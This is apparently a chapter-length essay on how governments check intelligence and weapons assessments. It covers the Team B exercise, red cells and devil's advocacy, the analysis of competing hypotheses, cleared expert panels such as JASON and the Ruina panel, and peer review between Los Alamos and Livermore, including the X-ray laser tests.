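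The B teams and the agencies' analysts drafted their studies separately, then met for three formal confrontations. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to argue with eminent opponents, and one official later called the result "an absolute disaster for the CIA". The outcome of such a debate depends on the participants' rank and speaking skill as well as the evidence.

### What the Pipes panel concluded

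American nuclear doctrine held that neither superpower could win a nuclear war, because each could destroy the other. The Pipes panel argued that Soviet leaders rejected this idea and were building forces to fight, survive and win such a war. It accused American analysts of mirror-imaging, the mistake Tucker later found in biodefence research. It said they relied too much on "hard" data about weapons and neglected Soviet history, institutions and military writing. The panel also complained, with some justification, that the NIEs contained no evidence for their claims that Moscow sought only parity or wanted to limit the arms race.

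But the panel's own claims about Soviet aims were no better supported. According to Prados, its members picked their favourite quotations from Marxist-Leninist writings. They cited an eighteenth-century Russian commander's treatise on the "science of conquest" as proof of an aggressive tradition. Raymond Garthoff, a specialist at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that the title means the "science of winning", which every army studies.

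The panel also treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. It found no Soviet system that could detect submarines by means other than sound, and from this it suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed such systems and would deploy more within a few years. That was possible, but the panel would also have found nothing if Soviet research had failed. The CIA later reasoned the same way about Iraq's mobile laboratories.

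### The predictions and what happened

Some of the panel's statements were specific enough to compare with later information.

| What the Pipes panel wrote in 1976 | What emerged later |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would probably build hundreds of Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had 235 in 1984, less than half the number in the forecast |
| The civilian economy's needs were unlikely to restrain Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Spending on military hardware was almost flat from 1976 to 1981, according to the CIA |
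| Mobile equipment and existing anti-aircraft missiles "could" together provide a significant missile defence | No such defence appeared |
| The Soviet Union might already have submarine detectors that did not rely on sound | GAO found no Soviet capability that could reliably locate even one submerged American missile submarine |

The forecasts about bombers and the economy were wrong. The other two statements are harder to score, because a writer who uses "could" or "might" commits to very little. The estimates of when Libya could complete a warhead have the same problem. Cahn and Prados, who chose most of these examples, are severe critics of the panel, so the table is not a fair sample of what the panel wrote.

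The panel's forecasts about bombers and spending had both failed before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, so the changes he began do not excuse them. The panel should not be blamed, however, for failing to foresee the end of the Soviet Union. William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, told a Senate hearing in 1993 that no projection could have envisioned the changes Gorbachev began.

The panel's report also supported a wider fear that by the early 1980s Soviet missiles would be able to destroy most American missiles in their silos. Such an attack required very accurate missiles. In the mid-1980s, Prados writes, the agencies quietly halved their estimates of the accuracy of the most dangerous type. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that even if the Soviet Union had been able to mount such an attack, this would probably have brought it no political gains, because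 the outcome was so uncertain.

### The case for Team B

Two senators defended the exercise in separate statements attached to the 1978 report. Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming argued that the NIEs had been wrong in the same direction for ten years. By his account, the agencies first judged that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States. When it approached the American number, they said it was unlikely to exceed that number by much, and when it did, they said it would not seek decisive superiority. If that account is right, the agencies shared a blind spot, and adding more internal reviewers would have done little good.

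Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who later chaired the commission on secrecy, defended the Pipes panel against the complaint that it represented only one segment of opinion. He wrote that the experiment was meant to find out why earlier estimates had misled their readers, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with those estimates. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that Kennedy had campaigned on.

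The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that outside review was legitimate and that the B teams had made some valid criticisms. It found the technical panels the most rewarding because the two sides had learned from each other, but concluded that the choice of members for the Pipes panel had "predetermined" the outcome. The committee did not try to judge whose estimates were correct, which Wallop thought made its findings about quality meaningless. His objection is a good one, and it also means that the committee's praise for the technical panels does not show that their estimates were right. The agencies later revised their estimates of Soviet missile accuracy, which suggests that both sides can still be mistaken after a constructive exchange.

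Moynihan proposed judging any line of argument by how well it "predicted and explained recent events". In 1978 he thought the panel's report was likely to predict better than the National Intelligence Estimates had, but its bomber and spending forecasts failed that test.

Admirers still credit the panel with changing how the CIA thought. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of the panel's report and argues that mirror-imaging and political pressure continue to distort American assessments. Both are real dangers, but people can be right to warn about mirror-imaging and still be wrong about their adversary.

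The 1976 NIE was much gloomier than its predecessors, but it is unclear how much Team B changed it. The Senate committee rejected a press report that the panel had turned the estimate around "180 degrees", and Bush denied that pressure from the panel had influenced the judgements. Prados thinks the exercise emboldened agency officials who already held darker views, especially in the air force. The final text was so close to their views that the CIA added dissenting notes to its own estimate, including one on the Backfire bomber. Senator Gary Hart complained that the B teams had "intimidated and stifled" more balanced views. If he was right, the exercise reduced the independent criticism that the estimate already received.

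### The Red Cell and the 2004 law

Within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet set up the CIA Red Cell, a small group of analysts whose job was to provoke thought and suggest what their colleagues might have missed. Two of its secret papers leaked in 2010. One described the possible consequences if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, and the other suggested ways to keep up European support for the war in Afghanistan.

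A red cell paper usually does not claim that its scenario is likely, which frees the writer to explore unpopular ideas. It also means that nobody can score the paper's accuracy afterwards. A reader who changes her mind because of the paper may leave no record of the change.

In July 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee reported that the agencies had not used red teams or devil's advocates to challenge their assumptions about Iraq's weapons. That December, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which required the new director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carried out alternative analysis "as appropriate". The phrase gives the agencies wide discretion, and they can comply without changing any of their conclusions.

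There is little public evidence that either the Red Cell or the law has changed a major judgement. The best-known test of alternative analysis since then came in 2011, when the CIA believed it had found Osama bin Laden in a compound in Pakistan. Shortly before the raid, Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, had a small group of analysts review the evidence again. Some put the chance that bin Laden was there as low as 40%, while the CIA's leading analysts put it above 90%. The review gave President Obama a wider range of views, but he still ordered the raid. Bin Laden was there, though a single outcome cannot show which estimate was better.

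### Pretended and sincere dissent

Assigning a devil's advocate takes few resources and no extra security clearances. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that pretending to disagree would have the same effect as disagreeing and designed experiments to compare the two.

In one of them, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant exchanged arguments with three supposed colleagues about how much compensation to award in a legal case. The researchers had written all the colleagues' arguments beforehand. Two colleagues always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high award. The researchers presented that dissent either as sincere or as a role they had assigned, and used the same wording in both cases.

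When participants then listed their thoughts, those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to produce more arguments for the view they already held, nearly the opposite of what a manager would want.

Participants in that experiment did not know the devil's advocate's real opinion, which might have explained the result. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to hold a different view. The study also measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed. Sincere dissent did better than all three kinds of devil's advocacy.

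Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that a person who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can debate in the same way with someone who is pretending. She adds that even a mistaken dissenter can free others to speak. These experiments did not involve intelligence analysts, and more or better ideas do not guarantee a more accurate estimate. Still, the experiments suggest that an agency should look for people who already disagree before assigning anyone to play devil's advocate. Britain had such people in Brian Jones's branch in 2002 but did not let them read the report.

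### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

Agencies also try to improve the way a single analyst reasons. The most prominent structured technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the former CIA officer Richards Heuer designed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst proceeds in roughly this order:

1. She lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side.
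2. She marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation.
3. She removes or downgrades evidence that fits all the explanations equally well.
4. She prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, checks how far this depends on a few items, and notes what future evidence would change her mind.

In Curveball's case, the third step should have reduced the weight that analysts gave to his technical accuracy.

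In a 2016 review for the RAND Corporation, Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce found that American agencies did not systematically assess whether structured techniques worked. In a small pilot comparison, intelligence reports that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications than other reports. But careful analysts may be more likely to use the techniques, which could explain the difference, and a report that considers many outcomes can still favour the wrong one.

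A randomised experiment avoids the problem of who chooses the technique. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two equal groups. One group had half a day's training in the technique and used it, while the other used whatever method it liked. Everyone had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 pieces of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

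| Result | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Took account of how common each tribe was | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Took account of how well evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 (60%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

The training changed how people worked but made no clear difference to how often they were right. The neglect of population shares helps to explain why. The published probabilities imply that the 12 pieces of evidence alone fitted the Acanda tribe about as well as the Conda. The deciding factor was that the Conda were six times as common, and the technique has no step for taking that into account. This would be a serious fault in judging a suspicious laboratory, because secret weapons programmes are rare.

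The trained analysts also departed from the method. Only five of the 25 followed the instruction to rely solely on inconsistent evidence, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own tables. Dhami and colleagues point out that Britain's Defence Intelligence also changed the method in its manual, where it tells analysts to add up scores for how well the evidence fits.

The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The difference of three percentage points is compatible with anything from a loss of about 24 points to a gain of about 29. The task was also simpler than real intelligence work, because the evidence was reliable and the list of explanations was complete. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails to help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. That is reasonable but unproven, since a table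 might help most when there is too much evidence to remember.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities analysts gave in the same experiment. The trained group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. Statistical corrections, including averaging several analysts' judgements, worked better. Because both papers use the same participants, they count as one test.

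Other results are mixed. In an earlier experiment with 24 people, the technique reduced confirmation bias only in those with no experience of analysis. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that the standard layout of the table did not reduce the bias, but swapping its rows and columns did. They also found that most of the Dutch military analysts they tested did not show the bias, so the technique may address a problem that many analysts don't have. The technique also leaves a written table that someone else can check, which may be more useful than its effect on the person filling it in.

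### When a rival team adds a second bias

Moynihan's defence of choosing reviewers who disagree with an estimate works only if someone already knows which way the estimate is wrong. On Iraq's biological weapons, reviewers who suspected the agencies were too complacent would have helped before 1991 but would probably have made the 2002 estimate worse.

How much a reader should learn from a rival team depends on how likely the team was to object anyway. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an estimate is too low. A balanced team might object 80% of the time when the estimate is too low and 20% of the time when it is not. If that team objects, she should raise her figure to 80%. A team of pessimists might object 95% of the time when the estimate is too low and 80% of the time when it is not, so their objection should raise her figure only to 54%. But if the pessimists conclude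 that the estimate is not too low, she should drop to 20%, because that conclusion goes against their inclination.

A one-sided panel can be useful if readers know how its members were likely to lean and the members are willing to report a result they dislike. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence preferred "broadly representative" panels with closer supervision. Another option is to appoint two panels with opposite leanings and pay most attention to the points each concedes to the other.

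A rival team should also have to produce its own forecasts. The advisory board and Bush had agreed that the B teams would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 NIE, but the Pipes panel spent much of its effort criticising far older estimates. Finding fault with old estimates is easier than making new ones and carries less risk of being wrong. If both sides had given probabilities for the same questions, such as how many bombers the Soviet Union would have in 1984, later officials could have compared their scores.

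Rival teams provide an even more independent check if they can gather their own evidence. For a suspected biological weapons programme, that might mean questioning the informant or having another laboratory test the sample, as the army and Porton Down did with Yellow Rain. It also helps if the teams expect to still exist when the truth becomes known. The two American nuclear weapons laboratories have competed for decades and have reputations to protect, whereas the B teams finished their work within months.

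## Outside experts with security clearances

Analysts inside an agency can see the secret evidence, but they often share the agency's assumptions. Governments therefore give security clearances to some outside scientists, who are less likely to share those assumptions but otherwise couldn't see the evidence. These scientists can then read it and go back to their universities.

American officials were consulting outside experts on biological threats before the CIA existed. In 1940 the country's health officials and the army's Chemical Warfare Service agreed that biological weapons were mostly useful for sabotage. The army's surgeon general still wanted defences, so the government asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee. According to Okutani, the committee reported in February 1942 that biological warfare was "distinctly feasible", and this overcame the military's reluctance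 to invest in it. Like officials at the time, the committee's members judged the threat mainly by what science made possible.

Another panel reported in 1949 that the United States might be behind in biological weapons, and mainly recommended better medical and civilian defences. A year later the military decided to develop weapons instead. Cleared experts can share their sponsor's assumptions, and a sponsor can ignore advice it does not like.

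### How JASON works

The usual model for a cleared panel is JASON, a group of a few dozen academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960. Most of its early members were physicists, but it now includes biologists and computer scientists. Members meet for several weeks each summer in California to work on problems that government agencies bring them.

JASON's existing members choose new ones, whom the government then investigates and clears. An agency proposes a question, and JASON can decline it or negotiate the wording. The agency decides which compartments of classified information members can see for each study. The finished report goes to the agency that paid for it, which usually decides whether the public sees any of it. In 1967, for example, JASON members advised against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but the public could not read their report until 2003.

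In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding JASON after the group refused to admit people DARPA had proposed. Another Pentagon office took over the contract. When the Pentagon ended that arrangement in 2019, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons took over. A group with only one customer might have had to accept that customer's candidates or close.

The wording of the question put to a panel matters as much as the choice of its members. If the CIA had asked a panel of engineers in 2002 whether a truck could carry the equipment Curveball described, the engineers could have honestly answered yes. To be useful, they would have needed permission to ask how anyone knew that such trucks existed.

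### The 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment

In April 2004 a presidential directive required regular assessments of the biological weapons threat to guide spending on defences. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was responsible for them. Battelle completed the first in nine months, and DHS sent it to the White House on 31 January 2006. It covered 28 biological agents and was classified. At DHS's request, the National Research Council set up a committee to review the methods.

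The assessment used an event tree, which divides an attack into steps and lists the possible outcomes of each. The steps might include which agent a group chooses, whether it obtains the agent and whether the police stop it. Analysts give every outcome a probability, often by asking specialists. They multiply the probabilities along each path by the harm at the end, then add up the results for all the paths.

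Engineers use the same method to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear reactors. It suits that purpose because accidental equipment failures are not deliberate. Terrorists, however, may study a target and choose the best moment to attack, and the committee's main objection was that the assessment did not treat them as intelligent adversaries.

Suppose, for example, that a group that attacks has a 70% chance of choosing agent A and a 30% chance of choosing agent B. An attack with either agent has a 50% chance of succeeding. A successful attack kills 1,000 people if it uses A and 800 if it uses B. The government then buys a vaccine that prevents 90% of the deaths from A.

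| | Expected deaths from A | Expected deaths from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the vaccine | 350 | 120 | 470 |
| After the vaccine, if the group's choices stay the same | 35 | 120 | 155 |
| After the vaccine, if the group switches to B | 0 | 400 | 400 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine appears to prevent two-thirds of the expected deaths. If the group learns about the vaccine and switches to the other agent, the vaccine prevents only 15% of them. An official comparing the vaccine with a hospital programme that would help against both agents could easily choose the wrong option.

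One alternative is to model the government and the attacker as opponents in a game. The government chooses its defences first, and the attacker then picks whatever does the most damage. This can overestimate the risk instead, because real groups, like Aum Shinrikyo, have incomplete information and limited skills, and they may keep using a method they know. A model with a perfectly informed attacker gives a worst case, which is useful for planning but does not estimate what will probably happen.

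Steven Bennett, who worked on the assessment at DHS, and several academic colleagues argued in 2010 that analysts could keep using event trees if they took the probabilities of an attacker's choices from a model of how he decides, and revised them when defences changed. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but in giving it they conceded that fixed probabilities are not enough.

### Mistakes in the mathematics

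The National Research Council committee's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) also identified simpler faults, including mathematical and statistical mistakes that had "corrupted results". It criticised probability models that were needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the available data.

Extra detail can make an estimate worse. If an attack has 16 steps and analysts set the probability of each one 10% too high, their final figure will be about 4.6 times the correct one (1.1¹⁶). Each guess might still look reasonable to the specialist who supplied it.

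Another problem was that DHS expressed the risk from each agent relative to the others, which the committee thought hid information that decision-makers needed. If a new defence halved the risk from every agent, each agent's share of the total would stay the same, and the defence would seem to have achieved nothing.

The committee concluded unanimously that DHS needed a better assessment as a basis for its decisions. A statistician or an operations researcher would notice most of these faults, and the committee had both. A panel of only microbiologists might have checked the data on each agent but missed the arithmetic errors.

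### What the department changed

DHS was already planning its next assessment, due in 2008, when the committee issued an interim report. The 2006 assessment had described each agent only by its infectious dose and death rate. According to Okutani, DHS planned to add more properties of each agent, more information on data quality, and more genetically altered microbes. It also planned to include the "worried well", healthy people who seek treatment after an attack.

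Some of these were sensible improvements, but they would make an already complicated model larger, and none would make the terrorists in it respond to defences.

The committee gave DHS its draft in January 2008 for a security review, and the final report came out on 26 September. In the meantime the department prepared a technical reply to the draft, DHS (2008). The delay matters even if nobody caused it deliberately, because for eight months the organisation under review could study the criticism and work on its answer while outside specialists could not read the draft or the reply.

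DHS then posted the 272-page review on its website with its response, which is more than many sponsors do. It promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future assessments, but DHS decided which ones qualified. The later assessments were also secret, so outsiders could not easily tell how far DHS had kept its promise. The council's broader review in 2010 still found many of DHS's models too complex.

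The published review nevertheless let outside specialists argue about adaptive attackers without knowing which agent DHS had ranked first. The committee that reviewed the FBI's anthrax science declined to read classified documents, so it could not have reviewed DHS's work in the same way.

### The Ruina panel and the 1979 flash

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded two flashes of light in quick succession somewhere off southern Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces this pattern because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and all had come from nuclear explosions.

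President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked a panel of nine scientists to review the evidence. Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it. The members could see classified data. They judged that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though they could not rule one out. The White House released an edited version of their report in 1980.

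Their main reason was the readings from the satellite's two light sensors. For a distant explosion, the ratio between the readings should have stayed fairly constant, but it changed during the second flash. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors from close by.

Other reviewers with access to secret data disagreed. Specialists at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the weapons laboratories thought an explosion was more likely. They doubted that debris could match the pattern of an explosion so closely, and thought the satellite's age might explain why its sensors gave different readings. The Naval Research Laboratory studied underwater sound recordings and also concluded that there had been a nuclear test.

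Critics have pointed out that the White House had a political interest in the panel's conclusion. A confirmed test would have put pressure on Carter to act against South Africa or Israel, the main suspects, shortly before an election. That interest is a reason to examine the panel's work closely, but it does not show that the members adjusted their conclusions to suit it. Most had established reputations and no need to please the president.

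No government has admitted to a test, so nobody can be certain which side was right. Later open research has tended to contradict the panel's conclusion. In 2018 the researchers Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that radioactive iodine in Australian sheep, together with the underwater sounds, pointed to an explosion.

The panel was very capable, but its members were not fully independent of one another. Richard Garwin and Richard Muller both belonged to JASON, and Muller had been a student of a third member, Luis Alvarez. Most were physicists or engineers. They may have been especially good at finding a flaw in a sensor, but less suited to weighing that flaw against underwater sounds and political intelligence.

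### JASON and ageing plutonium

In 2006, JASON studied the narrower question of how long the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons last. Plutonium slowly damages itself through radioactive decay, and officials had earlier estimated that the cores would last 45 to 60 years. If so, the United States would soon need a large factory to make replacements.

The two laboratories that design nuclear weapons studied old plutonium and samples whose aging they had sped up. Their results implied much longer lifetimes. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, asked JASON to check the work.

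JASON's members read the classified data and questioned the scientists. They found that most types of core had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had a way to deal with the exceptions. The agency published a short summary. The finding weakened the case for the new factory the agency wanted, so JASON was evidently willing to disappoint a sponsor.

The study was a check on reasoning, because most American cores date from the 1980s and nobody can observe one at the age of 100 until the 2080s. But JASON still existed when more was known, and it looked at the subject again in 2019. It reported that too little priority had been given to research on ageing by the government, and urged the government to restart production of the cores as quickly as possible. The Ruina panel disbanded after its report, so it never had to reconsider its answer.

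JASON also had an easier task, because it was studying a material and the laboratories could make more samples if reviewers doubted the first ones. Someone judging a foreign biological programme usually has to contend with deliberate deception and cannot obtain new samples on request.

### The Biological Sciences Experts Group

In the letter introducing its 2005 report, the Silberman-Robb Commission told President Bush that the agencies still knew "disturbingly little" about many adversaries' weapons programmes. It thought they needed much closer ties with biologists, and proposed a national biodefence initiative with four parts:

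- a standing advisory group of biological scientists;
- a programme to bring biologists and health professionals into government service;
- postdoctoral fellowships in biodefence and intelligence;
- scholarships for graduate students in relevant fields.

The first proposal led to the Biological Sciences Experts Group, which began work around 2006. *Experts Advise IC on Classified Biosecurity Activities* (Aftergood, 2010) describes an internal paper that set out the plan. Twelve scientists from outside government, supported by a larger network, would help the intelligence agencies design experiments, decide how to collect information and interpret results. They were not to collect intelligence or write intelligence analysis themselves.

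A centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence managed the group, and agency representatives supervised it. The government did not name the members, though they could identify themselves. In August 2010, Aftergood reported in *ODNI Advisors on Bio Sciences Keep Low Profile* that the office had answered his request for records by saying it could not disclose a single fact about the group's work. The group may have prevented serious mistakes, but outsiders could not know whether it had.

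In May 2026 a hostile witness, the CIA operations officer James Erdman, told a Senate committee that the group had outgrown its original role. He said in written testimony, which the committee's chairman and a colleague sent to the CIA (Paul and Johnson 2026), that the group's scientists had evaluated raw intelligence, drafted papers to support finished analysis and done laboratory research on sensitive weapons topics. If he is right about the papers, the scientists came close to doing what the original plan had ruled out, and they might have been reviewing conclusions they had helped to write.

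Erdman also alleged that officials had waived the usual counterintelligence checks on members, and that some members held government research grants or had worked with Chinese scientists on coronaviruses. Senator Rand Paul, chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, said in his opening statement that the system "was not independent" and "was a circle". He named Ralph Baric, an American coronavirus researcher who had collaborated with a scientist in Wuhan, as a member who had advised on the origin of COVID-19.

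According to Erdman, Baric gave the centre a set of slides on 28 January 2020 that mentioned a possible laboratory leak. Two days later, after talking to staff at the centre, which was his sponsor, he supplied a version without that discussion. If this account is accurate, the adviser with the apparent conflict of interest had raised the possibility himself. There could be an innocent explanation for the change, and it is hard to interpret without both sets of slides and the messages sent in between.

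The testimony warrants caution. Erdman had worked on a task force set up by Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. Democrats and some intelligence insiders had feared that the task force would help bring the agencies under President Trump's control, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard ends intelligence reform task force after less than a year* (2026). No Democrats took part in the hearing, which a CIA spokeswoman called "dishonest political theater", according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA whistleblower accuses Fauci of misleading intelligence community on COVID-19 origins* (2026).

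Erdman argued that scientists without clearances had reached the right answer about COVID-19's origin before the agencies did. The origin is still in dispute, so their conclusion cannot yet count as a success for open analysis. Erdman also said of cleared scientists, "We desperately need their expertise," according to Rev's transcript, *COVID-19 Whistleblower Hearing*.

By April 2026, the centre that managed the group was weeks from closing as the agencies reorganised their work on biological threats, according to Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026). It is unclear whether the group will continue after the centre closes.

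### The limits of cleared panels

The four American panels differed most in who chose their members and how much the public could read.

| Panel | Who set the question | Who chose the members | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council committee on bioterrorism risk | DHS | The National Academies | A full report, after security review |
| Ruina panel | The White House | The White House | An edited report |
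| JASON on plutonium | The agency overseeing the laboratories | JASON's existing members | A short summary |
| Biological Sciences Experts Group | The intelligence agencies | The intelligence agencies | Nothing official about its advice |

Too few outside experts have clearances. Few leading biologists have the time or desire to undergo a clearance investigation, and some have difficulty getting a clearance because of the country they come from. Those who do take part tend to be asked again. In a narrow field, the best-qualified people have usually received funding from the same few public agencies and may have worked with the laboratory under suspicion.

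A sponsor that excluded everyone with such ties might have nobody left who understood the work. It could instead keep a few of these specialists for their knowledge and leave the final judgement to people from neighbouring fields. At a minimum, officials who read the panel's advice should know who is on the panel and who pays them.

Dependence on the sponsor is harder to remove, because the sponsor controls the evidence as well as the money, and reviewers cannot request files they do not know exist. JASON is independent largely because it chooses its own members and has several customers. The National Academies also have other clients, and their reputation would suffer if they approved poor work. Members of the Biological Sciences Experts Group were also well known, but a mistake that stayed secret would not have harmed their careers. AI companies that hire third-party evaluators face similar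 choices about who picks the reviewers and who can publish.

Officials can also publish a panel's conclusion but withhold the reasons or the dissents. The claim that independent experts agree is then one more that outsiders have to take on trust. A sponsor could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start to publish the question, the members' names and as much of the reasoning as security allows, whatever the panel concludes.

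Cleared experts may be unable to answer public criticism because the facts they need are classified. Their critics inside the government have the same difficulty. The Naval Research Laboratory's report on the 1979 flash stayed secret for decades after the White House published the Ruina panel's doubts. Scientists outside government could therefore read the case for a meteoroid in some detail, but had little more than leaks and summaries of the case for a bomb.

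## Two nuclear weapons laboratories checking each other

Most cleared panels meet for a few weeks or months at a time, but for nuclear weapons the United States keeps two complete, permanent design laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. Each has the staff, computers and clearances to work through the other's calculations.

Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, Edward Teller, who later sat on the 1970 task force on secrecy, argued that Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly and needed a rival. The physicist Ernest Lawrence supported him. Livermore opened in 1952 as a branch of Lawrence's radiation laboratory at Berkeley (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Science & Technology Review*, 1998).

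Los Alamos then weakened Teller's argument by designing and building the first hydrogen bomb, which exploded two months after Livermore opened. According to Invention & Technology's *What Edward Teller Did*, Teller followed the explosion on a seismograph in a Berkeley basement. Livermore tested its first two devices in 1953, and both were far less powerful than predicted.

The government kept both laboratories and had them compete to design new warheads. Neither could publish its weapons work, so each was the other's most knowledgeable critic. Test explosions settled many of their disagreements. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes a nuclear test as "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design. After the United States stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories had to rely much more on reviewing each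 other's work.

### How the checking works now

Each laboratory uses its own computer codes and physics models to predict how a weapon will behave. For example, the two use different equations of state for plutonium, which describe how the metal responds to pressure and heat. If teams with different assumptions get similar results, both laboratories tend to trust those results. If the results differ, the teams look for the reason and usually learn something about their models.

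Both laboratories depend on the records of past nuclear tests, so their work is not completely independent. An error in an old measurement could skew both codes in the same direction, and the matching results would look like confirmation.

The most formal check on existing weapons began in 2008. It works as follows:

1. The director of one laboratory chooses questions about the safety, reliability or effectiveness of a weapon for which his laboratory is responsible.
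2. A team at the other laboratory studies them with its own methods and codes.
3. The team reports directly to the director who asked.
4. The director's own designers respond.
5. He uses both the report and the response in writing his annual assessment letter on the state of the weapons.

By law, the secretaries of energy and defense must pass the directors' assessments to the president unchanged, though they can add comments. Since 2003, the law has also required a red team to challenge the designers' assumptions. Its members come from both design laboratories and from Sandia, a third laboratory that makes the non-nuclear parts of weapons. One weakness of the 2008 process is that the director whose weapon is under review chooses the questions.

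Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, according to the National Academies. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about half involve only the laboratory's own staff. Another quarter include people from elsewhere in the nuclear weapons complex, and the remaining quarter include people from outside it.

Some earlier checks were more thorough. In 1996 and 1997, two independent teams each made an in-depth study of the design, test history and inspection records of the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. Officials later replaced this kind of review with smaller ones that seemed less cumbersome. In 2001, the government asked Livermore to refurbish the W80, a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed. Livermore had to understand the design thoroughly before changing it, and had a strong reason to look for mistakes because it was about to become responsible for the weapon. Los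 Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work.

### The claims for the X-ray laser

In the early 1980s Livermore was trying to power an X-ray laser with a nuclear explosion. The device would turn some of the bomb's energy into narrow beams in the instant before the explosion destroyed it. Its supporters hoped to use it in space against Soviet missiles as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan launched after a speech in March 1983.

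The research was also a form of threat assessment. In GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), the Department of Energy argued that the United States had to do the research itself to judge the potential of Soviet work on such weapons. An exaggerated result at Livermore could therefore make the Soviet threat look worse, as successful American germ-weapons experiments had made Germany look more dangerous in the Second World War.

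The main claims concerned brightness, which is the power of a beam divided by the solid angle into which it spreads:

*brightness = power ÷ solid angle*

A beam that spreads one-tenth as widely in each direction fills one-hundredth of the solid angle, so it is 100 times as bright for the same power. In theory, better focusing could therefore make a beam enormously brighter. The brightness goal for Livermore's first design, Excalibur, remains classified, but published accounts put the goal for a later idea, Super-Excalibur, about a million times higher.

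In December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief American arms negotiator, that one such laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) notes that Super-Excalibur was then mainly theoretical and that nobody had tried it in a nuclear test.

### A false signal in the instrument

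In the underground tests, the laser beams struck reflectors made of beryllium, and instruments recorded how brightly the reflectors shone. But the bomb also heated the reflectors, and oxygen in them could glow without the laser. Suppose the instruments recorded 100 units of light, 70 of which the heated reflector would have given off on its own. Attributing all 100 to the laser, rather than 30, would overstate its power more than threefold. To measure the light caused by heating, scientists needed a control, such as a reflector exposed to the explosion but shielded from the beam.

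George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, pointed out the problem in a memo soon after a seemingly successful test in December 1983. In August 1984 Los Alamos included a laser in one of its underground tests, measured the output differently and found little or no sign that it was working. After Livermore reported a much brighter beam from a test in March 1985, Los Alamos physicists calibrated the reflectors during another of their tests and confirmed that they could produce a false signal. An internal Livermore review in June 1985 also found serious problems.

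An insider therefore seems to have spotted the error first. Los Alamos added its own measurements, which were harder for Livermore's managers to dismiss than one employee's memo. But only a laboratory with access to nuclear tests could make such measurements, whereas many more people can check a result in open research. When John Kepros and colleagues reported an X-ray laser in Utah in 1972, other scientists could attempt the experiment, and their failures helped to expose what Optics & Photonics News' *The History of the X-Ray Laser* calls a "false alarm".

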